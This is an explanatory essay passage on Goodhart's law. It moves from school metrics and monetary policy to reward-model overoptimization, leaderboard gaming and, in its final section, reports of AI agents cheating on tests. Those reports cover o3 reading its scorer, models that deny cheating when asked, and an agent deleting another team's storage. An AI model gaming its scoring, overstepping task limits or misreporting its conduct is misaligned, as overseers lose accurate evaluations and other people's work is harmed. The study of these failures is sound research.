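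Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* distinguishes two kinds of failure that both apply to the money supply. A "transfer failure" occurs when someone learns a correct relationship but the world changes before they use it, while a "non-interference failure" occurs when their own action disrupts the relationship. By these definitions, the 1971 reform caused a transfer failure in the Bank's forecasts, and the later calls for Special Deposits added a non-interference failure.

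### Is there a place for spent slack?

Strictly speaking, none of the four variants of Goodhart's law covers Bateson's case. The definition requires the relationship between goal and proxy to collapse, but at the school it holds exactly.

One can make room for it by changing the goal from this week's learning to learning over a year with repairs in it. For a week with a repair,

learning = *T* + *U* − 3 · max(0, 6 − *R*),

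where *T* is tested hours, *U* untested hours and *R* the reserve. The last term is zero as long as the reserve is at least 6 hours. Below that, every hour taken from it costs 3. This is a change of regime at a threshold, so the case becomes extremal. An authority that had only ever seen schools with 8 hours in reserve could not have learned about the last term from its data.

Mateusz's typology, written up at the research organisation Convergence Analysis from a colleague's ideas, traces every Goodhart problem to a mistaken belief about causes. People may be wrong about which variables affect which, what form the effect takes, or how random influences are distributed. For example, they may assume that very severe accidents are rarer than they are, which leaves them badly prepared for the worst ones. A head who spends the reserve because she underestimates repairs has also made a mistake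 about randomness.

She may, however, know the risk precisely and spend the reserve anyway, because the authority judges her on this year's score and a successor will deal with the roof. Bateson's argument holds whether or not she knows the risk. The idea that all such problems come from ignorance also fits Campbell's case poorly, unless one counts only the authority's ignorance, because the teachers understand the causes better than anyone.

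A theorem about incomplete measures offers a more promising link. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. Raising any feature uses up limited resources, and the proxy depends on only some of the features. As the proxy approaches its maximum, every feature it omits falls to its lowest value, because otherwise someone could raise the proxy further by moving resources from an omitted feature to a measured one.

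The school's score includes neither untested lessons nor the reserve. If the head maximizes it without restraint, she ends up with 40 tested hours and nothing else. Goodhart's case (the loss of untested lessons) and Bateson's case (the loss of the reserve) then occur together, because she loses everything the score leaves out.

That result does not mean that the outcome must be worse. At 40 tested hours, learning is 40, more than the 32 the school began with, until something breaks. Neth makes the same point with two features *x* and *y*, such as happiness and beauty, whose sum is the true value. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

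2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

Maximizing *x* alone ends at *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0. The total falls from 6 to about 4.25 for someone who started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 for someone who started with 2 of each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition under which maximizing a proxy eventually does harm. Neth objects that their theorem guarantees harm only if some ignored feature can fall far enough, and that the condition excludes any case with a limit on how bad things can get.

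The theorem covers the loss of slack only if spare hours count as something the school values and the score omits. Bateson would have resisted counting them this way, since he did not value flexibility for its own sake. The objection matters in practice because the authority could add music to the test, but it could value a spare hour correctly only if it knew which shocks were coming and how much harm each would do.

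### One principle or three?

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for a single principle. It begins with Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials, afraid of plague, paid for dead rats and later for rats' tails. People delivered thousands of tails. Soon officials saw tailless rats running about the city, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some residents had started rat farms. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their now worthless rats.

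John and colleagues call such events "proxy failure" and argue that the same process underlies Goodhart's law, Campbell's law, the Lucas critique, drug addiction and some animal displays. In their account, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. Pressure toward failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer several ways of raising the proxy, some of which serve the goal less well than others. This pressure does not always cause failure, because other forces can keep the proxy aligned with the goal.

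The agents need not intend anything. Early in a primate pregnancy, the mother's body once used a hormone as a sign that the embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a mimic of the hormone, mothers' bodies came to require more of it, and embryos now produce enormous amounts. Selection alone produced this escalation, and John and colleagues use the same reasoning to merge the four variants. They treat the regressional and extremal variants as errors of inference that become real failures once somebody acts on them, and the adversarial variant as a special case of the causal one.

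This is a good argument for treating Goodhart's and Campbell's cases as related. In both, somebody tries to raise the score, and it rises in a way that bypasses learning. At the school, the "agents" in Goodhart's case would be possible timetables, from which the head selects the one with the highest score. That stretches the meaning of "agents", but the argument still applies. The theory also usefully predicts that both cases bring more trouble when the stakes are higher and the systems more complicated.

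Some of the commentaries printed with the article question how much the principle covers. Jakob Kapeller and his co-authors note that a proxy can be bad without any process that makes it worse. Profit is supposed to indicate that a firm performs well, but scientific publishers earn margins of 20–40% partly because researchers write and review for them unpaid. In their reply, John and colleagues accept the point and distinguish "open" failure, where the proxy is poor for outside reasons, from "closed" failure, where optimization makes it poor. They add that relying more on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse, so the two can call for opposite responses.

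Bateson's case falls outside both kinds, because the school's score does not fail. John and colleagues also use "slack" differently from Bateson. They mean weak selection on the regulator, which allows a useless proxy to survive. They expect pressure from above to keep proxies accurate, since a firm whose sales department inflates its figures must correct them or eventually go bankrupt. For Bateson, slack keeps a system alive, and competition is one of the forces that remove it. More competition could therefore correct a false score but also reduce the slack a system needs, and an authority that knew only the single principle would miss that loss.

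Another commentary, by Zeb Kurth-Nelson and others, is closer to Bateson's remark about maximizing single variables. They argue that a changing variety of proxies protects a system, and that problems arise when the system gets stuck on one, as in addiction. But variety is not slack either, because a school judged on five measures can fill all 40 hours as easily as a school judged on one.

John and colleagues mention the best example of Bateson's mechanism in the exchange only in passing. A newborn marsupial has to crawl to a teat, and those with strong forelimbs get there first. John and colleagues suggest that this race may have committed marsupials to limbs that could not later evolve into flippers or wings, which would explain why there are no marsupial whales or bats. This is speculative, but if it is right, the strong forelimbs did what selection favoured them for, and the only loss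 was in the range of forms that later marsupials could evolve.

The three warnings sound alike because they share a general principle, that people optimize for only some of what they care about. But an inspector could not use that principle to decide whether to set a new test, collect data on music or count the spare hours. The remedies partly overlap. Manheim recommends secrecy and randomization against gaming. If the authority drew the tested subjects by lot each year, the head could no longer favour them and leaked questions would be harder to obtain, but the lottery would not protect the reserve.

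### How one mechanism sets off another

In a real school, the cases would rarely stay separate for long. Suppose the authority expected learning of 51.2 in Goodhart's case, finds only 32, and concludes that the school has not gone far enough. It then orders the head to put the reserve into tested subjects as well, which uses up the slack. The score reaches 80, so learning should be 64 by the ratio, but it is 40, and the next repair brings it down to 22.

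A loss of slack can in turn lead to cheating. After the repair in Bateson's case, the score has fallen from 50 to 27.5, and the teachers have no spare hours to make up the lessons. If their pay depends on the score and they have the leaked questions, 5 hours of drill will bring the score back to 47.5, and the authority will think the school has almost recovered even though learning has fallen to 17.

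Cheating can also create a false regularity. In Campbell's case, the school's records show 60 points from 20 tested hours, or 3 points an hour, while other schools get 2. If the authority attributes this to good teaching and orders other schools to copy the timetable, their scores will not change.

Efforts to stop corruption can also use up flexibility. Suppose new audits and paperwork take 6 of the school's 8 reserve hours. The teachers stop cheating and learning returns to 32, but the next repair leaves 4 hours of work undone and learning falls to 20, lower than when they cheated. John and colleagues call this cycle a "proxy treadmill", in which agents find a way around a measure, regulators add requirements, and agents find a way around those. They expect bureaucracies to grow as a result, and cite the historian Jerry Muller's complaint that metrics shift time from doing work to documenting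 it.

University grades may show where this kind of escalation leads. As grades rose, employers and admissions offices learned less from them, and institutions began to look at other things. Princeton tried to stop the inflation on its own, but no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually dropped the policy. The grades had risen under the kind of pressure Campbell described, but the difficulty of lowering them is closer to Bateson's account of habit, because too many people had come to rely on high grades for one university to lower them alone.

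## Overoptimization in machine learning when nothing reacts to the measure

In a school, somebody almost always has a stake in the score, so it is hard to tell what would go wrong if nobody did. In machine learning, a researcher can test this by keeping the measure unchanged while an algorithm with no job or budget to protect raises the score. If results on the actual goal still get worse, overoptimization does not require Campbell's mechanism, in which people corrupt a measure because they gain from it.

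### The founding experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before the answers get worse. This would have required human raters to judge a very large number of answers, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality of the answers. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers kept 10% of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

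They raised the proxy score by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* sampling, which selects the answer with the highest proxy score from *n* answers to a question. With both methods, the true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Nothing in this experiment reacted to the measure. Both reward models stayed fixed, so each answer kept the same two scores throughout. In best-of-*n* sampling the policy also stayed the same, and only the choice among its answers changed. Reinforcement learning changed the policy, but Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively. Overoptimization can therefore occur without Campbell's mechanism, though that mechanism may well add to it elsewhere.

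### The curve

To compare light optimization with heavy, Gao and colleagues measured how far each policy had moved from the *reference policy*, the one they started with. If the reference policy gives answer *y* with probability π₀(*y*) and the new policy gives it with probability π(*y*), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, is

KL = Σ π(*y*) · ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)),

where the sum covers all possible answers. KL is zero if the policies are identical. A policy that always gave one particular answer, which the reference policy gives once in 20 tries, would have a KL of ln 20, or about 3. At a KL of 20, that answer would be one the reference policy gives about once in 485 million tries. For best-of-*n* sampling, KL is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to about 5.9 and the best of 60,000 to about 10.

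For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, *d*, as their distance. The gain in true score over the reference policy, *R*, closely followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Broadly, α sets how fast the true score climbs, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. The researchers chose the first formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000. The second formula cannot be right very close to zero, because its slope there is infinite.

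Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.4 in the formula for reinforcement learning. The slope of the curve is α − β − β ln *d*, which is zero when ln *d* = α/β − 1 = 1.5. The gain disappears when ln *d* = α/β = 2.5.

| *d* | KL | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The peak is fairly broad, so a developer who stops at a *d* of 3 or 6 still gets more than 90% of the maximum gain. Past the peak the gain shrinks, and under this formula it reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, whatever the values of α and β.

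KL measures optimization pressure well only within a single method, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-*n* sampling to achieve the same improvement. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the true score reached a higher peak. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL.

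### Later experiments

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when the true score is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the rise and fall of the true score is better established than the exact formula.

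Others use a rubric, a fixed list of criteria for each question, and have an AI judge check an answer against it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a cheap judge's scores. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one from another company graded the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. On medical questions, the cheap judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias could not make its scores fall while the cheap judge's rose.

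Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln *M*, KL)),

where *M* is the number of comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and the peak true score rose almost exactly in line with √(ln *M*). For the smallest proxy, ln *M* without the square root fitted nearly as well. Either way, more data brings quickly diminishing returns: 500 times as many comparisons raise √(ln *M*) by only about 40%. The experiments used best-of-*n* sampling and an idealized version of reinforcement learning, so the formula still needs testing with human raters and real training runs.

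### Why the best-scoring answers get worse

Choosing the answer with the highest score partly selects for error in the score, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* compares this to an auction in which every bidder honestly estimates the value of an item worth $10. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the winner has probably overestimated, even if nobody cheats. Similarly, an algorithm that searches more answers is more likely to find one whose score is too high.

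Error in the proxy does not by itself explain why the true goal falls, because if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected goal keeps rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues conclude that there must be another cause, mainly the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimization reaches answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the reward model gives them higher scores even where extra length no longer helps.

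A small example can produce the whole curve. Suppose that a policy's answers come in three kinds:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 9.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed but impressive | 0.1% | 2 | −2 |

The proxy is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000. With best-of-*n* sampling, the chance that no flawed answer turns up is 0.999^*n*, and the chance that all the answers are ordinary is 0.9^*n*. The average results are:

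| *n* | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 34 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 1.33 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | −0.90 |

At first, increasing *n* mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones. Once *n* exceeds 34, a good answer is nearly always available, and increasing *n* further mostly turns up flawed ones. The proxy score rises throughout.

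The fall happens because the proxy overrates the answers it scores highest. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, a proxy that made the best possible use of its comparisons would never cause such a fall. Its score for each answer would be the expected quality given the data, so stronger optimization would at worst stop helping. In the example, such a proxy would have to give the flawed answers a low score, or at least one reduced to account for uncertainty.

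### How often large errors occur

Errors do more damage when very large ones are not too rare. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Financial returns are a standard example. The normal distribution has a *light tail*.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how this affects developers who try to keep a policy close to the reference policy. If the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the restriction lets true quality rise without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have enormous proxy scores and very little KL divergence from the reference policy, yet are no better than it.

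Suppose the reference policy gives a certain useless answer once in a trillion tries, and the proxy scores that answer at 1 million. A new policy gives the answer once in 100,000 tries and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is higher by 10, but its KL from the reference policy is only about 0.00015. A limit on KL would not rule out the new policy, because almost all of its answers are unchanged.

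Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found only small gains, and only in strings the chatbot would almost never have written. Heavy tails therefore probably did not cause the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on quality, as in the example with three kinds of answer. They acknowledge that a stronger search might still find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might differ from the public ones.

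*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to four outcomes. It defines the proxy as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the goal and ξ is the error, then considers only the cases where *M* exceeds a threshold *m* and lets *m* rise without limit.

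| Outcome | What happens as *m* rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, which approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal has the larger variance, the outcome is benign, even if the two are correlated. The expected goal grows in proportion to *m*, while the correlation among the selected cases shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*. By Strathern's wording the measure has failed, because it no longer distinguishes between the selected cases. But selecting on it has worked very well, so the collapse of a correlation alone does not show overoptimization.

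Their strong case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. The expected goal then shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b* − 1), where *m* is the threshold and a larger *b* means a lighter tail. Raising the threshold tenfold cuts the goal to a hundredth if *b* is 3 and to a thousandth if *b* is 4. A lighter tail therefore makes the outcome worse here, whereas a heavier tail makes it worse when the errors are independent. To predict the outcome, a developer needs to know how common large errors are and which answers have them. These results describe only the limit of unlimited optimization and do not locate the peak.

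### A correlation that holds only under the old policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in terms of this kind of failure. First, the proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations and actions that a reference policy produces, since otherwise it was never a reasonable proxy. Second, a policy optimized for the proxy must earn less true reward than the reference policy. The definition depends only on results, not on whether the designers would have rejected the method.

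One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The goal is to shorten commutes, and the proxy is average speed, which is normally higher when commutes are shorter. But when an algorithm trained the self-driving cars to maximize average speed, they blocked the on-ramps. Traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while the cars waiting to join it stood still, and the simulation's measure of commuting time rose about 25-fold.

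In the example with three kinds of answer, the correlation between score and quality is 0.91 under the reference policy. Among answers chosen as the best of 1,000, it is −1, because almost all of them are either good or flawed, and the flawed ones score higher. Average quality drops below that of the reference policy once *n* passes about 360. Reward hacking, by this definition, is a stricter condition than overoptimization. On the curve with α = 1 and β = 0.4, overoptimization begins at a *d* of 4.5 and reward hacking at 12.2.

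Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is close to Goodhart's sentence of 1975. His "observed statistical regularity" corresponds to a correlation under the reference policy, and his pressure for control corresponds to optimization. They also require that the goal end up worse than before, a condition that Goodhart's sentence doesn't include. The relationship between broad money and income, for example, could have collapsed without leaving anyone poorer.

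The two cases differ most in what breaks the correlation. In Britain, it failed because banks and companies responded to new conditions, whereas an answer does not respond to its score. Both cases involve something that hardly varied in the old data. In Britain this was the gap between interest rates, which people then closed. Flawed answers were consistently rare in the machine-learning data, but a search then looked among rare answers. Gao's experiment therefore supports the statistical half of Goodhart's law but is not evidence about how banks or companies behave. The statistical half is the warning that Goodhart and Crockett gave in 1970 about relationships estimated under old rules.

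### Stopping early

Machine-learning researchers have long faced a related problem called *overfitting*. A model trained on a limited set of examples first learns patterns that hold generally, then starts to fit accidents of those examples. As a result, its performance on new examples improves and then often gets worse. For example, a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten noisy points but may swing wildly between them. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal includes performance on other examples.

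The usual remedy is *early stopping*, in which researchers test the model on held-back examples during training and stop when the results get worse. A developer using a reward model could likewise ask people to judge some of the policy's answers at intervals. Comparisons held back from the reward model's training would not be enough, because they contain mostly ordinary answers, and the problem is with the unusual answers that optimization finds.

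Because the peak is broad, a rough estimate of it may be good enough. But early damage can be hard to see. At the peak of the three-kind example, only about 3% of the chosen answers are flawed, so a person who checked 20 of them would have about an even chance of finding no flawed ones.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. Gao's formulas are a partial answer, since they predicted results well beyond the data they were fitted to. But developers have to measure the true score to estimate α and β, so the formulas help little where people cannot recognize a good answer. Maier and colleagues also think the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default. Their case for this is weaker, because an unknown breaking point may be far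 away, and an imperfect proxy can still produce the benign outcome.

### Staying near the reference policy

Many developers subtract a penalty proportional to KL from the reward, so that the policy gains nothing from a small rise in score that requires a large change in behaviour. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked no better than stopping early. The true score at any given KL was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

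A penalty can also be too weak to offset a bad proxy. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model for citations, legal jargon and length, and tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions. Despite a small KL penalty, its accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. Most of the drop occurred because the answers grew until they hit the length limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), which cut off the final line where the model had to state its answer.

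Laidlaw and colleagues give a mathematical reason for staying close to the reference policy, but recommend another measure of distance, the *chi-squared divergence*. In the simplest setting it is

χ² = Σ π(*y*)² / π₀(*y*) − 1.

If *r* is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and each gain is in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) · χ²)) / *r*.

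This formula guarantees a true gain of at least 1.9 standard deviations for the best of 34 answers in the three-kind example, where the actual gain is 2.5. For the best of 1,000, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula does not guarantee any improvement. Chi-squared divergence rises steeply when a policy often gives answers that used to be very rare, and the proxy is least reliable on those answers.

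Training a language model without any penalty lowered its true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94, so the choice between the two made little difference. What the penalty applied to mattered more in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time chooses almost the same actions as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts out of the healthy range. Penalizing only differences in actions brought no improvement over the reference policy, but penalizing differences in both the actions and the situations they led to brought most of the improvement that training on the true reward would have achieved.

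These comparisons use the best penalty strength for each method. Choosing that strength and estimating *r* both require the true reward, which developers usually lack. A strict penalty also rules out unusual answers that are better than anything the reference policy normally produces.

### Better proxies

The curve for reinforcement learning suggests that improving the proxy can allow much larger gains. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a *d* of 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the best gain from 1.8 to 3.1. Another option is to collect fresh comparisons on the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model. If α and β stay the same across rounds and the distances add up, *k* rounds multiply the best gain by *k*. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they note that the gain cannot keep growing this way indefinitely.

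Where a proxy is accurate also matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated that a proxy can misgrade most answers and still guide training almost perfectly, as long as it ranks the top 10% correctly. A proxy that is wrong only about the best answers eventually fails. The researchers therefore had an AI refine its rubrics by comparing several excellent and varied answers. On health questions, a model trained with the refined rubrics beat a stronger model 34.4% of the time, against 21.7% with the original rubrics. The same AI wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, which may have inflated the result, but the score on a separate health benchmark also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35.

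Yang and colleagues borrowed a remedy for overfitting and randomly ignored some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. When they dropped about half of the criteria on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when they kept them all.

All of these improvements bring the proxy closer to the source of the judgments. In Gao's experiment that source was the gold model, whose judgments were correct by construction, but human raters can be wrong. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by choosing between clips of its attempts, and it learned only to look as if it were grasping the ball. A reward model that predicted those raters' choices perfectly would have given these fake grasps the highest score.

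## Machine-learning systems and people that respond to the measure

Nobody in Gao's experiment gained anything from a high score, but many people outside the laboratory do. Applicants benefit when lenders give them high credit scores, and developers benefit when their AI models do well in the public rankings that investors follow. A capable model may also have a stake in its score when developers train and test it on tasks whose scoring it can interfere with, though this is more doubtful. Campbell's laws might apply in all three settings.

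### People who change their data

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, quote Goodhart's own 1975 sentence and ask what happens when people can alter the data a model uses to judge them. In their example, a statistician fits a model to old data, which are clean because nobody had a reason to alter them. She publishes the model, and later applicants respond to it.

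Suppose that a lender predicts how reliably people will repay from their savings *x*, using the formula α + β*x*. An applicant can show savings of *x* + *m* by borrowing from relatives for a day. This costs him (*c*/2)*m*², so small changes are cheap and large ones expensive. He chooses *m* to maximize

β*m* − (*c*/2)*m*².

The slope of this expression is β − *cm*, which is zero when *m* = β/*c*. Borrowing that amount raises his prediction by β · β/*c* = β²/*c* and costs him β²/(2*c*), half of what he gains. If each £1,000 of savings adds 4 points and *c* is 2, he borrows £2,000 and gains 8 points at a cost equivalent to 4 points.

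Everyone with the same *c* adds the same £2,000, however much they really have. The lender still ranks the applicants correctly, and she can correct the scores by subtracting 8 points from each. But this doesn't stop the borrowing, because an applicant who didn't borrow would now score 8 points too low. Everyone still goes to 4 points' worth of trouble to get the score they would have had if nobody had borrowed.

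The correction is different if the cost depends on the percentage by which people inflate their savings. The rich then add more than the poor, so the lender has to reduce the slope instead. She needs a new slope *b* that satisfies

*b* + *b*²/*c* = β.

With the same numbers, *b* is 2. Applicants respond by doubling their apparent savings, so 2 points per unit of apparent savings equal 4 points per unit of true savings.

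Hennessy and Goodhart propose a general procedure that gives the right correction in both cases. For each candidate model, the statistician works out how people would respond to it, alters the old data accordingly, and then checks how well the model predicts. However, she needs to know what manipulation costs, and the cost may vary from person to person. If one applicant has a *c* of 2 and another a *c* of 8, the first gains 8 points and the second 2, so the score partly reflects whether an applicant has rich relatives. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which such differences make it impossible to remove the bias.

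When a model uses several inputs, the total bias is the sum of β²/*c* across them. One input with a slope of 4 gives 16/*c*, while four inputs with a slope of 1 give only 4/*c*. Ridge regression, a standard method that limits the sum of the squared slopes to prevent overfitting, therefore also limits manipulation. Averaging two models can also help. If one uses only savings and the other only income, and both are equally hard to manipulate, the average halves the effort applicants put into manipulation. This partly supports Campbell's preference for several indicators, as long as each takes separate effort to falsify, which was not true of the test scores in Chicago's schools.

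Hennessy and Goodhart point out that the usual check, testing the model on held-back data, fails to detect the bias because those data are as free of manipulation as the training data.

This account of Goodhart's law is closer to Campbell's law than to the version Goodhart gave in Sydney. Unlike the British companies of 1972, these applicants change a figure because a decision depends on it. The formula also quantifies Campbell's first law, since doubling the weight on an input doubles the manipulation and quadruples the error. His second law does not apply, because borrowing for a day does not change whether an applicant will repay.

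### Developers and public rankings

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to rate each model, much as game results are used to rate chess players. According to the programmer Simon Willison, people now judge billions of dollars of investment by these ratings, so developers have a lot to gain from a high rating.

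*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few developers could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

If the 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. A developer that publishes that rating gains those points through luck and selection alone. New votes on the chosen version would remove the advantage, provided that the site discarded the old ones. If the versions really differ, part of the gain is real, but only as a gain in appeal to this site's visitors.

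Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received about 29.7%. Developers can train on such data, and by a conservative estimate, even a limited extra amount could raise performance on questions like the site's by up to 112%. That figure comes from a fixed set of questions and an automatic judge, not from new votes, so it does not show how far a developer could climb the real ranking. Still, training on the site's data resembles the coaching that Koretz found in schools.

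Some inflated scores are not the developers' fault. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines the "winner's curse", which the auction example illustrated. If a model gets 80% of 400 questions right, its score has a standard error of 2 percentage points, which is more than the gap between many rivals. On 7 of the 14 benchmarks the paper covers, its correction lowers the top score by more than 1 point, and on 12 of them it puts more than one model in the leading group. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and it would occur even if every developer submitted only one model and ignored the result. A developer that tests 27 versions and reports the best score exploits the same luck deliberately. Using more questions reduces both problems, but halving the standard error takes four times as many.

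People can also falsify the votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) cites several studies of vote manipulation and other attacks on rankings, as well as the selective disclosure that Singh and colleagues described.

*The Trust Paradox* (2026) suggests that a ranking can keep its influence, and so remain worth gaming, even when its users distrust it. All eight computer scientists interviewed for the paper distrusted the rankings, but all still used them as a rough guide. They relied more on colleagues when choosing a model, and pressure to beat the best published score was concentrated in language research. Eight people cannot represent a profession, but their answers fit Campbell's law, which ties an indicator's corruption to how much people use it, not how much they believe it.

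### Models that cheat

A model that acts as an *agent*, carrying out a task over many steps with access to files and programs, can sometimes raise its own score without the developer telling it to.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published early measurements of cheating by models in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of research-engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. On the research tasks, the model could read the code that calculated its score. Cheating in Chicago's classrooms was likewise more common where teachers tested their own pupils. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its conduct matched what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times.

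Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cybersecurity tests cheated at least sometimes, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It did not prompt any model to cheat. A second AI model checked each run for violations and may have missed some, so AISI treats the resulting rates as lower limits.

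In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, a startup compares 20 models on the same 25 scenarios. Some of the results are:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
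| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, puts the cheating rate of Opus 5.5 between 1.2% and 7.8%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom models is clear. The gap also shows that training on scores does not inevitably make a model cheat often, since all these developers use such training.

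Gray Swan's broad definition includes tampering with the scorer, which matches Campbell's first law. It also includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in shared storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. This is an example of Campbell's second law, because the measure of free space was accurate but the deletion damaged the work.

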